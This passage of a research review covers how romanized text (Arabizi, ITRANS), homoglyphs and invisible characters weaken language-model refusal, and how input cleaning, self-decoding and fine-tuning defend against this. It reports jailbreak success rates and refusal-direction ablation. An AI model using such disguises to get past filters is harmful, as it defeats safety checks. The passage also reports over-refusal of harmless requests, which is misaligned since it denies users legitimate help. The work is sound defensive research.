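The correction hardly affects the Qwen models, whose gaps all stay above 58 points. But it shrinks Llama 3.1 8B's gap on Arabizi from 22 points to about 3, which suggests that this model engages with nearly all the Arabizi it can understand.

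A model might also choose the right option by matching the sounds of the romanized words without understanding them. Bin Safi repeated the test with the options in English, which rules this out. Scores fell to between 47.0% and 75.5%. After the same correction, Qwen3-4B still identified the meaning of 42% of the Arabizi requests while engaging with 4%, but Llama's gap on ITRANS disappeared.

The test is easier than an ordinary chat in one respect, because the question tells the model which script or romanization the text is in. Someone who types a request in Arabizi seldom says so, and the model has to recognize it. This missing hint may explain some of the gap. Running the same test without naming the script would show how much.

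The models seldom refused a request even when they could identify its meaning. Bin Safi counted a request as understood if the model chose correctly in at least three of the four positions. The models refused 18% of those requests and 8% of the rest.

### Removing the refusal direction

Models still refuse some romanized requests, and Bin Safi tested whether those refusals rely on the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's activations that helps trigger refusal. Bin Safi took the direction from requests in the usual script, then removed it while the model responded to rewritten requests it had previously refused. Removing a random direction instead ended none of these refusals.

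| Model | Rewritten form | Engagement | Refusals tested | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Arabizi | 52% | 17 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Arabizi | 56% | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Arabizi | 88% | 38 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | English with digits | 90% | 41 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | English with digits | 88% | 46 | 0% |

Bin Safi sees two patterns. When a model reads the rewritten text poorly, the usual refusal direction produces its few refusals, but most requests don't activate it. Something other than this direction produces the refusals in models that read the text well.

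The data don't clearly support dividing the romanized-text results into good-reading and poor-reading groups. The good-reading results all come from English with digits and the poor-reading ones from Arabizi, so the type of rewriting could explain the difference instead. Gemma 3 27B is also hard to place. Bin Safi puts it in the poor-reading group, although it engages with Arabizi as often as Llama 3.2 3B engages with English with digits.

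Its 45% may not be a step towards the second pattern, because the removal was also weaker in the Gemma 3 models than in Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.2 3B is also hard to interpret, since removing the direction ended only 22 to 30% of its refusals in ordinary English. The experiment establishes that refusals of Arabizi in three Gemma models depend at least partly on the same direction as their refusals of Arabic.

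### A failure rate of 99%

Ifebi and colleagues reported much higher failure rates in *Minionese*, which covers 18 languages and three models. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 15% of harmful requests in Hindi script and 99% of the romanized versions. For Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, romanizing Korean requests raised the rate from 14% to 98%. On Llama, the rate was 99% for romanized Korean and 97% for romanized Chinese.

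Ifebi and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they count a response as a success whenever their judge model does not classify it as a refusal. A filter first removes responses that are very short, contain invalid characters or are in an unexpected language. Fluent text about the wrong subject passes the filter and counts as a success. The filter's high pass rate therefore only shows that the models wrote proper sentences, though the researchers take it as confirmation that the failures are genuine safety failures.

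Both studies took their requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and they share two models. The next table shows Bin Safi's results for those models. Its third column counts responses roughly as Ifebi and colleagues did:

| Model | Form | Not refused | On topic | Specific harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabizi | 88% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ITRANS | 91% | 25.5% | 4.5% |
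| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabizi | 88% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ITRANS | 76% | 12.0% | 3.5% |

By this count, Llama 3.1 8B fails on 91% of the ITRANS requests, close to the 99% in *Minionese*, although only 4.5% of its responses contained specific harmful content. The two studies may well describe the same behaviour, but they used different romanizations of Hindi, and Ifebi and colleagues allowed responses of up to 512 tokens rather than 96, which leaves more room for harmful detail. Relabelling the *Minionese* responses with separate categories for misreading and harmful help would settle the question.

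Ifebi and colleagues conclude that romanization weakens refusal in languages that don't normally use Latin letters. Russian is an exception, because Qwen2.5-7B refused romanized Russian requests more often than English ones. They attribute the weaker refusal to a missing harm signal, but this explanation is untested because the probe results and separation scores they report come from translations in each language's usual script.

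In contrast, *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a benchmark of 12 South Asian languages, found that models complied less often with romanized prompts when they had to answer in a fixed format. However, most of the underlying tasks were harmless, and the scoring treated malformed answers as abstentions.

### Recognizing risk in Roman Urdu

Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, tested commercial models on Roman Urdu. They wrote 400 messages in three versions: English, Roman Urdu mixed with English, and Roman Urdu with little or no English. The messages express indirect suicidal thoughts, distress, threats or emotional manipulation. Seven models had to answer YES if a message contained any of these and NO otherwise.

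The study therefore measures whether a model recognizes risk, which is related to refusal but different from it. A person who hints at suicidal thoughts needs a supportive response rather than a refusal to talk.

Each cell gives the percentage of messages a model flagged in English, in the mixed version and in Roman Urdu:

| Model | All four categories | Indirect suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
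| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49 / 45 / 46 | 95 / 78 / 86 |
| GPT-4o | 53 / 47 / 57 | 96 / 81 / 91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72 / 76 / 80 | 96 / 89 / 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 / 52 / 48 | 96 / 62 / 79 |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 72 / 66 / 73 | 97 / 69 / 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 / 17 / 17 | 81 / 30 / 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 / 39 / 43 | 91 / 59 / 77 |

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the Grok model with reasoning flagged more messages overall in Roman Urdu than in English, although Jamil and Rafi write that detection is consistently highest in English. The low totals in English suggest that some messages are poor tests of safety. One English example is "A person presents disagreement as unnecessary drama", to which a careful human might well answer NO.

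The results for messages about suicidal thoughts are more worrying. All seven models missed more of these messages in the mixed version than in English, and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 70 of 100. The models also did worse on the mixed version than on Roman Urdu with little or no English. If the only problem were unfamiliar Urdu words, adding English words should have helped.

The study has no version in Urdu script, so it can't separate the effect of the Roman letters from that of the language. It also has no harmless messages, so a model that answered YES to everything would get a perfect score.

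In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), models classifying hate speech labelled Roman Urdu more consistently than Urdu in its own script, which hints that Latin letters might even help. However, each form came from a different dataset, and the paper calls the pattern only suggestive.

### Three explanations for the lost refusals

Safety training might be tied to the script of its examples, the model might not understand the romanized request, or it might be able to recover the meaning but fail to use it. These explanations make different predictions:

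| Explanation | Asked what the text means | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tied to the script | Answers correctly | Gives harmful help | Helps as usual |
| Failure to understand | Gets it wrong | Writes about something else | Writes about something else |
| Failure to use the meaning | Answers correctly | Writes about something else | Writes about something else |

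Bin Safi's models gave very little harmful help, whereas a great deal would be expected if safety were simply tied to the script. A tie to the script could still explain a smaller part of the loss of refusals. Among responses that engaged with the request, by refusing it or by staying on topic, the share of refusals fell from 94% in Arabic script to 84% in Arabizi, and for Hindi from 94% in Devanagari to 79% in ITRANS.

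Refusal weakens somewhat even when a model appears to have read the request. The clearest case is Llama 3.1 8B on ITRANS, where only about a quarter of engaged responses were refusals. These shares may understate the weakening, because some refusals of romanized text probably came from models that could not read it.

Llama 3.1 8B seems not to have understood Arabizi, since it could identify few meanings and engaged with a similarly small number of requests. The Qwen models seem to have understood the meaning but failed to use it, since they did well on the multiple-choice test and then wrote about something else.

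Part of this disagreement is about what "understanding" means. The Qwen models can work out an Arabizi request when a question names the script and offers four possible answers, but not in ordinary conversation. Either way, the problem extends beyond safety. Across Bin Safi's ten models, refusal of harmful Arabizi closely tracked engagement with harmless Arabizi (a correlation of 0.96). A model that misses the harm in one Arabizi message is therefore likely to misunderstand a request for a recipe too. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only ten models and counts refusals of harmless requests as engagement.

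Khullar and colleagues found a similar split when models sorted health questions by urgency, a task that doesn't involve refusal. The models did worse on romanized questions. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.1 judge from Qwen3-32B's reasoning whether Qwen had understood each question. On a set with identical content in every script, 92% of the errors on romanized Hindi occurred even though Qwen had understood the question. For Telugu, which has less training data, 69% of the errors came from misunderstanding. This suggests that the balance between misunderstanding a question and understanding it but not using its meaning depends on the language.

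Models also misjudge Hindi questions in Devanagari, so romanization doesn't explain all of those errors. Khullar and colleagues therefore compared only questions that the model had understood in both forms. Romanization still lowered the score slightly, from 74.8 out of 100 in the usual scripts to 70.9 in Latin letters. The score combines missed cases and false alarms.

Aziz and colleagues found a decodable harm signal in low-resource languages, which also looks like unused information. But none of their text was romanized, and a signal of harm contains much less information than the full meaning of a request.

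### Models that read romanized text better

Misreading protects small models from giving harmful help, and a better reader loses that protection. The share of harmful requests that receive usable help is

harm = E × (1 − q) × u,

where E is the share of requests the model engages with, q is the share of those it refuses, and u is the share of the remaining on-topic responses that contain usable harmful detail. Suppose a model engages with 20% of romanized requests and refuses 80% of those. On-topic responses then make up 4% of the total. If a better reader engages with 95% and still refuses 80% of those, they make up 19%. It would have to refuse 96% of the requests it engages with to get back to about 4%.

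Gemma 3 27B kept far more refusals in Arabizi than most of the smaller models did. It also had the highest rates of any model for on-topic responses to Arabizi (14.0%) and responses with specific harmful content (4.0%, or 8 out of 200). Bin Safi suggests that larger models may show both patterns more strongly, in which case safety training in more scripts would help them more than it helps models that can't read the text.

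Large models seem to read romanized text fairly well. GPT-4o scored 78.5 on the health questions in Indian scripts and 75.9 on the romanized ones. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* found no clear difference in how well models understood Bengali, Hindi, Marathi or Urdu mixed with English when those languages were romanized rather than written in their native scripts.

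The best evidence on what stronger models do with harmful requests comes from Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave models a harmful request and the address of a web page that would help with it, then recorded whether the model fetched the page and whether its answer was harmful. Four commercial models gave harmful answers after 46.5% of fetches for requests in English and 67.2% for requests in Chinese or Hindi. In four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the rate was lower in Chinese or Hindi (58.4%) than in English (64.3%), mainly because of requests the models did not understand.

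Nawal and colleagues translated these requests into each language's usual script, so the results don't show how the models handle romanized text. Each of the ten models also fetched pages for harmful requests more often, on average, in six other languages than in English. The mean rate was 46.9% in English and 67.4% in the other languages. Fetching a page is only a partial sign of lost refusal, since a model can read it and still decline to help. The four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, all have successors. A current model could read Arabizi almost as easily as Arabic and refuse harmful requests in it just as reliably, or it could be the first to answer those requests fluently and harmfully.

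## Cleaning or decoding text before the model answers

A service can clean a message before a model reads it. Let C be a cleaning program, x a plain request and T(x) the same request in altered form. If

C(T(x)) = C(x),

the model receives identical text in both cases, and only chance can make it refuse one and not the other. But this holds only when the program produces exactly the same text from both versions. The difficulty is doing that without spoiling messages from people who had good reason to write as they did.

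Cleaning can restore refusal only to its plain-text level, so it may increase harmful answers from a model that seldom refuses plain-text requests. In Maddula's tests, Mistral 7B gave harmful help less often when requests contained look-alike characters, so perfect cleaning would probably have led to more harmful answers. But cleaning may also help ordinary users, because Zhang and colleagues found that models refused harmless requests far more often when they were written in look-alike characters than in plain text.

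The table lists six possible steps, starting with the one that changes text least.

| Step | Input → output | Repairs | Misses | Can damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | a + U+0301 → á | Different encodings of one letter | Everything else in this table | Almost nothing |
| Removing invisible characters | *garden* with U+200B inside → *garden* | Words that hidden characters split | Look-alikes | Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala words; some emojis |
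| NFKC | 𝖼𝖺𝗍 → cat | Styled and wide letters, ligatures | Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes | Fractions, powers, mathematical notation |
| Replacing homoglyphs | *cat* with a Cyrillic а → *cat* | Look-alikes on the program's list | Look-alikes not on the list | Russian and Greek |
| Restoring diacritics | *igba* → *ìgbà* | Missing marks | Words the context doesn't settle | Words that were already right |
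| Decoding first | *marhaba* → مرحبا | Romanized text | Ambiguous spellings | Anything the model misreads |

### Why NFC is the safest step

NFC only replaces character sequences with others that Unicode defines as the same text. It never changes text that uses only Latin-1, an older character set for Western European languages. The Unicode Consortium notes that much text is already in NFC, so a program mostly just runs a quick check. Applying NFC a second time changes nothing.

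NFC normalization erases a few distinctions. It replaces the angstrom sign with the ordinary letter Å, which hardly matters. It also replaces variant characters used in some Japanese names with their standard forms (U+FA19 becomes U+795E, for example), and people with those names may object.

NFC fixes decomposed characters but doesn't merge characters that merely look alike. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, describes Kikuyu texts in which keyboards and file conversions had introduced both decomposed and look-alike versions of the vowels ĩ and ũ.

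### Removing invisible characters

The zero width space (U+200B) is the easiest to remove. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a system for cleaning the text of scanned books, deletes it everywhere because scanning software inserts it inconsistently. Thai and Khmer writers use it to mark where a line may break, since they don't put spaces between words. Deleting it from their text removes a hint about word boundaries but no visible letters.

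The zero width non-joiner is different because Persian spelling needs it. *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025) lists its uses, which include plural endings, verb prefixes and compound nouns. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) reports at least one in 38% of the responses in a collection of Dari (Afghan Persian) writing about stress. Readers would usually understand the text without it, because informal writers often drop it or type a space instead. Removing it does serious damage mainly where it distinguishes two words, such as *tanhā* ("alone") and *tan-hā* ("bodies").

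*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) presents a detector of AI-written text that first removes every character Unicode classes as a format character, including the zero-width joiner, the zero-width non-joiner and the marks that control writing direction. This would damage Persian and Sinhala text. It would also split the emoji for a woman working in technology into a woman and a laptop, which are connected by a joiner.

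Removing these characters works very well on text that doesn't need them. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) ran altered documents through a cleaner before passing them to detectors of AI-written text. The cleaner deleted zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, then applied NFKC. One detector had a false-accusation rate of 98.5% when zero-width characters were inserted, and cleaning reduced it to 1.0%. The cleaner restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had changed characters that were in the original.

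### Why NFKC needs more care

NFKC discards formatting even when that formatting carries meaning. It turns "1½ tablets" into "11⁄2 tablets", which a model could read as eleven halves. In a physics question, ℋ and H may stand for different quantities, but NFKC converts both to H.

This is why the Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly. It compares NFKC to lowercasing, which helps find a text's core meaning but is not always an appropriate change to the text itself. *Institutional Books* follows this principle by using an NFKC version to check whether two passages match, but never storing that version or showing it to readers.

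NFKC would help refusal mainly with styled letters, where it let XGLM process text that the other thirteen models trained by Altıntaş and colleagues could not. A service can get much of this benefit by converting only runs of styled letters that form words, which leaves fractions, powers and single mathematical symbols unchanged.

### Replacing look-alike letters

A program can replace each look-alike with the Latin letter it imitates, but doing this throughout a message ruins real Russian and Greek. Every letter of Russian сахар ("sugar") has a Latin look-alike, so the word becomes *caxap*, and Greek ναι ("yes") becomes *vai*. In молоко ("milk"), a typical replacement table would change only the three o's, so a Russian sentence would end up with the mixture of scripts that the program was meant to remove.

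*Antares-Smaug* (2026) tests a more selective cleaner that replaces Cyrillic letters only inside Latin words. This leaves Russian text intact but misses words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as *ѕсоре*. Replacing the letters in those words too would corrupt real Russian words, such as сор ("litter").

The developers of this cleaner designed it using only four types of attack and finalized the code before they had results for the others, which helps guard against overestimating the defence. They wrote a second, broader cleaner with the full list of attack types in mind, and they disclose this in the paper. Neither cleaner reduced the success of two attacks that the paper calls floods, which is expected because those attacks don't depend on the odd characters that the cleaners remove.

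### Cleaning text with a language model

A fixed table misses look-alikes that nobody has listed. In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) found previously unseen look-alikes in offensive tweets every year from 2009 to 2022, so they tested whether language models could recover the intended letters.

Researchers took 1,000 real tweets containing homoglyphs and wrote out the normal spelling of each altered word, which gave them 2,433 altered spellings of 982 words. They then inserted these spellings into an existing collection of hateful and ordinary tweets to produce 29,846 altered tweets with known originals.

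In the direct method, the model replaces the non-Latin characters itself. In the indirect method, a program first replaces them with underscores and the model fills in the blanks. The table shows how similar the cleaned tweets were to the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match. The first column leaves out 1,100 tweets that the researchers used to develop their prompts.

| Method | 28,746 artificially altered tweets | 700 real tweets |
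|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Unidecode, a conversion program | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| NFC | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| No cleaning | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Direct cleaning by GPT-4o mini greatly improved the performance of four hate speech classifiers on real tweets. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.24–0.52 to 0.56–0.69, almost matching the 0.57–0.71 for tweets cleaned by people.

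The advantage over simpler programs is less certain. On real tweets, Unidecode did better than Llama with either method. Unidecode is also a weak baseline because it converts Cyrillic letters by sound. It turns Cyrillic р into *r*, so *apple* with one Cyrillic р becomes *aprle*. Cooper and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative, a table of look-alike characters.

Both models also censored swear words, sometimes replacing most of a word with asterisks when only one letter was a homoglyph. Llama often refused to clean the text, typically when the examples in its prompt contained offensive language. With one set of examples, it refused 95.1% of the tweets. A service that cleaned harmful requests this way could end up with no text to check, or with text missing the word it most needed to check. The direct method also has the model replace all non-Latin characters, which makes it unsuitable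 for messages in Russian.

### Giving the filter and the model the same text

Many services run a separate classifier in front of the model as a safety filter. The service should compute the cleaned or decoded text y = C(x) once and give y to both the filter and the model. Otherwise the model may answer a different text from the one the filter approved.

The mismatch can arise by accident. Altıntaş and colleagues list tokenizers with four different normalization settings. If a filter's tokenizer leaves text unchanged and the model's applies NFKC, the filter may fail to recognize a request in mathematical letters that the model receives as ordinary text. The opposite arrangement causes false alarms. For instance, a filter that strips Polish diacritics confuses *kąt* ("angle") with *kat* ("executioner").

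Keyword lists need the same cleaning as the messages. Arabic and Persian have separate code points for the letters kaf and yeh, and neither NFC nor NFKC merges them. In the Dari stress study, a mismatch between these code points left six categories empty without producing an error message. One of them, the closure of schools to students, appeared in 442 narratives, but the program recorded none of them. A list of forbidden words could miss matches in the same way, also without an error message.

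Giving the filter and the main model the same text is harder when cleaning loses information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied filters for models that accept both text and images in *Blind, Not Weak*. In their design, a model decoded a disguised request for the filter, but the main model answered the original. For requests inside images, decoding kept only 39.6% of the content words, while straight transcription kept 79.6%.

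Having the filter check both the decoded and undecoded text stopped more attacks, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests in all ten combinations of filter and model. No setup kept the attack success rate at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless requests. These requests came from a benchmark designed to provoke over-refusal, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The disguises also changed the text much more than a few odd letters would. For light cleaning, giving the filter and the model the same cleaned text avoids the problem.

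### Restoring missing diacritics

Cleaning programs more often remove diacritics than restore them. *DeBERTa-ConPara* strips all combining marks, which makes Yorùbá *ọjọ́* ("day") and *òjò* ("rain") identical. The broader cleaner in *Antares-Smaug* applies NFKC and removes accents that follow Latin letters. If it runs these steps in that order, it turns *ọjọ́* into *ọjọ* but leaves *òjò* alone, because NFKC can merge *ò* into a single character but not *ọ́*.

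Restoration is a harder task. Gali and Muhammad compared their own program, Yo-ByT5, with others on 3,330 Yorùbá sentences:

| Program | Parameters | Marked letters wrong | Marked words wrong | Share of errors that altered the words themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yo-ByT5 | 300 million | 10.1% | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| mT5-base | 582 million | 10.3% | 13.9% | 26.4% |
| gpt-oss:120b | about 120 billion | 28.4% | 34.2% | 22.9% |

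The last column counts errors in which the program replaced, dropped or added a word instead of just choosing the wrong mark. These errors are especially dangerous in a request, and Yo-ByT5 almost never makes them. gpt-oss:120b did worse on longer sentences, preserving the underlying letters in 53.4% of sentences under 60 characters but in only 3.0% of those with 240 or more.

Even Yo-ByT5 gets about one marked word in six wrong. If its errors were independent, it would get every word right in only about 18% of sentences with ten marked words (0.844¹⁰). About 78% of its training sentences came from the Bible, so it may do worse on chat messages.

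Results vary between languages and models. Gali and Muhammad cite a Romanian study by Nadăş and Dioşan in which several language models did worse than a program that copied its input unchanged. They also cite Toyin and colleagues, who found that several language models beat specialized programs on Arabic and Yorùbá. Current leading models may therefore do much better than gpt-oss:120b.

None of this work measured refusal. If a model already understands unmarked Yorùbá, restoring the marks can only add mistakes, and a wrong guess about *igba* changes the request. The cleaning program in the Kenyan speech paper sensibly converts a character only when the intended one is unambiguous, and otherwise rejects the line of text. A chatbot can't discard a user's message, but it can ask what the user meant.

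### Asking the model to decode first

Romanized text changes every character, so no small table can repair it. Bin Safi tested whether the model could repair it instead. In the first turn, the model rewrote the request in its usual script. The program then sent the rewritten text back to the model as a new request.

Five models received 50 harmful requests in each of three forms. The table gives the refusal rate for the rewritten request, then the rate after self-decoding and, in brackets, the rate for the request in its usual script.

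| Model | Arabizi | Hindi in ITRANS | English with digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 26 → 32% (98%) | 34 → 86% (100%) | 58 → 84% (98%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48 → 54% (98%) | 56 → 78% (98%) | 88 → 88% (98%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 → 20% (82%) | 32 → 66% (84%) | 74 → 42% (98%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 → 16% (94%) | 30 → 62% (92%) | 16 → 50% (100%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 → 0% (94%) | 14 → 44% (90%) | 20 → 30% (100%) |

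Refusal rose in 11 of the 15 cases. Bin Safi also calculated how much of the lost refusal came back:

gap closed = (after decoding − before) / (usual script − before).

For Gemma 3 4B on ITRANS, this is (86 − 34) / (100 − 34) = 79%, the best result. The average refusal rate across the five models rose from 33% to 67% on ITRANS, but only from 22% to 24% on Arabizi. Three models refused more often on Arabizi, by three, three and five requests out of 50.

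Arabizi did worse than ITRANS because its spelling is ambiguous. The character similarity between the models' rewritings and the correct text was 0.85 to 0.92 for ITRANS and 0.45 to 0.80 for Arabizi. If the model decoded the harmful word as a harmless one, it then answered the harmless sentence it had written. At most 2% of the responses to decoded Arabizi contained specific harmful content, so these failures were mostly answers to incorrectly decoded requests.

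Across the 15 cases, better decoding went with a larger share of the gap closed (a correlation of 0.62, or about 0.58 without the one case where refusals fell sharply). In that case, decoding did harm: Llama 3.2 3B refused 74% of requests in English with digits as written, but only 42% after rewriting them itself. Its rewritings were poor (a similarity of 0.54). Anyone who can make the decoding fail can therefore also defeat the method.

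A service could limit this risk by refusing if either version triggers a refusal, though *Blind, Not Weak* suggests that this would also cause more refusals of harmless requests. Bin Safi tested self-decoding only on harmful requests, so its effect on over-refusal is unknown.

The second turn also takes time and money. If a request is 40 tokens long and the response 400, rewriting the request adds about 10% to the text the model generates, and the response can't begin until the rewriting is done. The response may also arrive in Arabic script, which some people who write Arabizi can't read, so the service should ask for it in Latin letters.

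### Choosing steps for English, Persian and Yorùbá

Suppose a chat service has users who write in these three languages. It could keep each original message for its records and process a copy as follows:

1. Apply NFC.
2. Delete zero width spaces, and delete joiners and non-joiners between Latin letters. Keep non-joiners in Persian words and joiners in emojis.
3. Convert runs of styled letters to plain ones, but don't apply NFKC to the whole message.
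4. In any word that contains a Latin letter, replace listed Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes.
5. In Persian messages, replace Arabic kaf and yeh with the Persian letters.
6. Apply NFC again.
7. Give the result to both the filter and the model.

The second NFC step matters for Yorùbá. If an *ọ* is written as a Cyrillic о and a separate dot, the first NFC step leaves them apart because no single character combines the two. After step 4 replaces the Cyrillic о with a Latin o, the second NFC step can join it to the dot.

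Step 4 would be too aggressive for a service with many Russian users, because a single stray Latin letter in a Russian word would cause the word's Cyrillic look-alikes to be replaced. Such a service could apply the step only to words whose letters are mostly Latin. Step 5 is worthwhile because, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), studies have found that normalizing Persian letters can improve language models and translation, though the step slightly alters any Arabic that a Persian speaker quotes.

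| Message contains | Result |
|---|---|
| *garden* with a zero width space | *garden* |
| Persian *tan-hā* ("bodies") with its non-joiner | No change |
| Persian کتاب ("book") typed with an Arabic kaf | The Persian kaf |
| *ọjọ́* with two Cyrillic о's | *ọjọ́* in Latin letters |
| Unmarked *igba* | No change |
| "1½ tablets" | No change |
| Russian сахар ("sugar") in an English sentence | No change |

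The service should leave unmarked Yorùbá as typed, since restoring the marks would get too many words wrong. It should instead test whether its model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones when they are written without marks.

These seven steps don't help when Persian speakers write in Latin letters. Romanized Persian has no single standard spelling, so self-decoding may work as poorly as it did on Arabizi. The service could test this by comparing results with and without decoding on messages it identifies as romanized Persian. When the model's reading is doubtful, the service could show the user the decoded sentence and ask whether it is right.

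## Training models to refuse across ways of writing

A developer can also train the model to handle altered text without cleaning it first. Training might work on text that no cleaning program can safely repair, such as Arabizi or Yorùbá written without diacritics. In most experiments, however, researchers train the model on standard spelling and then test whether refusal carries over to other languages or forms. They rarely train on altered text, and when they do, they usually measure something other than refusal.

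### Fine-tuning and preference optimization

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. For a request x and a desired response with tokens y₁ to y_N, it adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two responses to each request, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. It compares the model with π₀, a frozen copy from before this stage. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, give the loss for one pair as

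loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β scales the effect of a change. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training makes the refusal four times as likely and the harmful answer half as likely, the loss falls to 0.59. It falls just as far if the refusal becomes half as likely and the harmful answer a sixteenth as likely, so DPO doesn't directly reward a well-written refusal.

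To train on altered text with either method, a developer adds copies of the training examples in which T(x) replaces x and the responses stay the same. For a harmless request, the SFT response is a helpful answer, and DPO trains the model to prefer that answer to a refusal.

### Why the harmless copies matter

If all the romanized examples in the training data are harmful, the model can reduce its loss by refusing anything in Latin letters, without learning anything about harm.

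Training a model to refuse can easily make it refuse harmless requests too, even when they use standard spelling. Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on refusals alone. After ten training steps, or 320 examples, three of the models refused 96 to 100% of harmless Arabic requests. The other two passed 80% by step 30.

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless version. They turned the harmful request into a template, translated it, and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received harmful answers in a 60-language test, then the percentage of harmless versions refused.

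| Model | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 / 10.3 | 3.0 / 13.4 | 1.4 / 6.3 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 / 23.2 | 3.0 / 13.5 | 1.3 / 6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 / 2.7 | 4.3 / 28.4 | 2.9 / 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 14.1 | 2.0 / 5.3 |

Even with the twins in the training data, SFT raised over-refusal in three of the four models. DPO then lowered it in all four, though Olmo still refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Llama's score on a school maths test also fell after training, from 84.0 to 68.5.

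### Arabic training tested on Arabizi

After the runs that trained only on refusals, Zbib and colleagues added helpful answers to the training data. The harmful requests came from an English dataset machine-translated into standard Arabic. For each model, they tried several mixtures and, among those that led it to refuse about 90% of harmful requests, chose the one with the least over-refusal. Four models did best with 5% refusals, while Fanar needed 20%.

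On 12,077 human-written prompts, mostly in standard Arabic, the chosen versions refused 90.0 to 92.8% of harmful requests and 14.0 to 22.6% of harmless ones. These results may be slightly better than they would be on new prompts, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the mixtures. Adding DPO lowered both rates in three models but raised both in Llama 3 8B, to 96.2% and 31.3%.

They used a separate set of 210 harmful and 520 harmless requests to compare forms of Arabic. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless requests refused. Only the last column is for fine-tuned models.

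| Model | Standard | Egyptian | Levantine | Noisy | Arabizi | Arabizi after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 94.8 / 10.8 | 95.2 / 31.3 | 94.8 / 17.1 | 91.9 / 33.8 | 70.0 / 45.0 | 74.8 / 43.3 |
| Fanar 9B | 93.3 / 5.8 | 88.1 / 7.7 | 88.1 / 5.2 | 86.2 / 8.7 | 43.8 / 3.3 | 53.3 / 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3 / 16.0 | 86.7 / 24.8 | 88.6 / 22.1 | 89.0 / 30.8 | 83.8 / 49.6 | 88.6 / 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.2 / 6.0 | 71.4 / 8.3 | 78.1 / 5.8 | 78.6 / 14.0 | 22.9 / 14.6 | 34.8 / 19.6 |
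| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 / 4.0 | 73.8 / 7.5 | 77.1 / 5.6 | 72.9 / 9.8 | 30.0 / 8.3 | 43.3 / 11.2 |

Dialects and noisy text weakened refusal much less than Arabizi did. But in ALLaM, Egyptian dialect and noisy text roughly tripled over-refusal while hardly changing how often the model refused harmful requests.

Fine-tuning raised refusal of harmful Arabizi in every model, but none reached 90% and three stayed below 55%. The harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, widened by 6.5 to 10.4 points in four models. In Llama it narrowed from 34.2 to 31.5 points, because refusal of harmless requests rose more than refusal of harmful ones. The automatic judge was least accurate on Arabizi, so small changes there are weak evidence of a real difference.

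None of the harmful training requests were in Arabizi, so these results show only how far training on standard Arabic transfers. Zbib and colleagues suspect that the lack of Arabizi limited the gains, but they did not test this.

### Refusals in poor Hausa

Lemofouet and colleagues machine-translated 10,000 prompts, with responses, from an English safety dataset into Hausa, and people corrected 3,000 of these examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either the corrected examples or all 10,000, then tested it on 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests.

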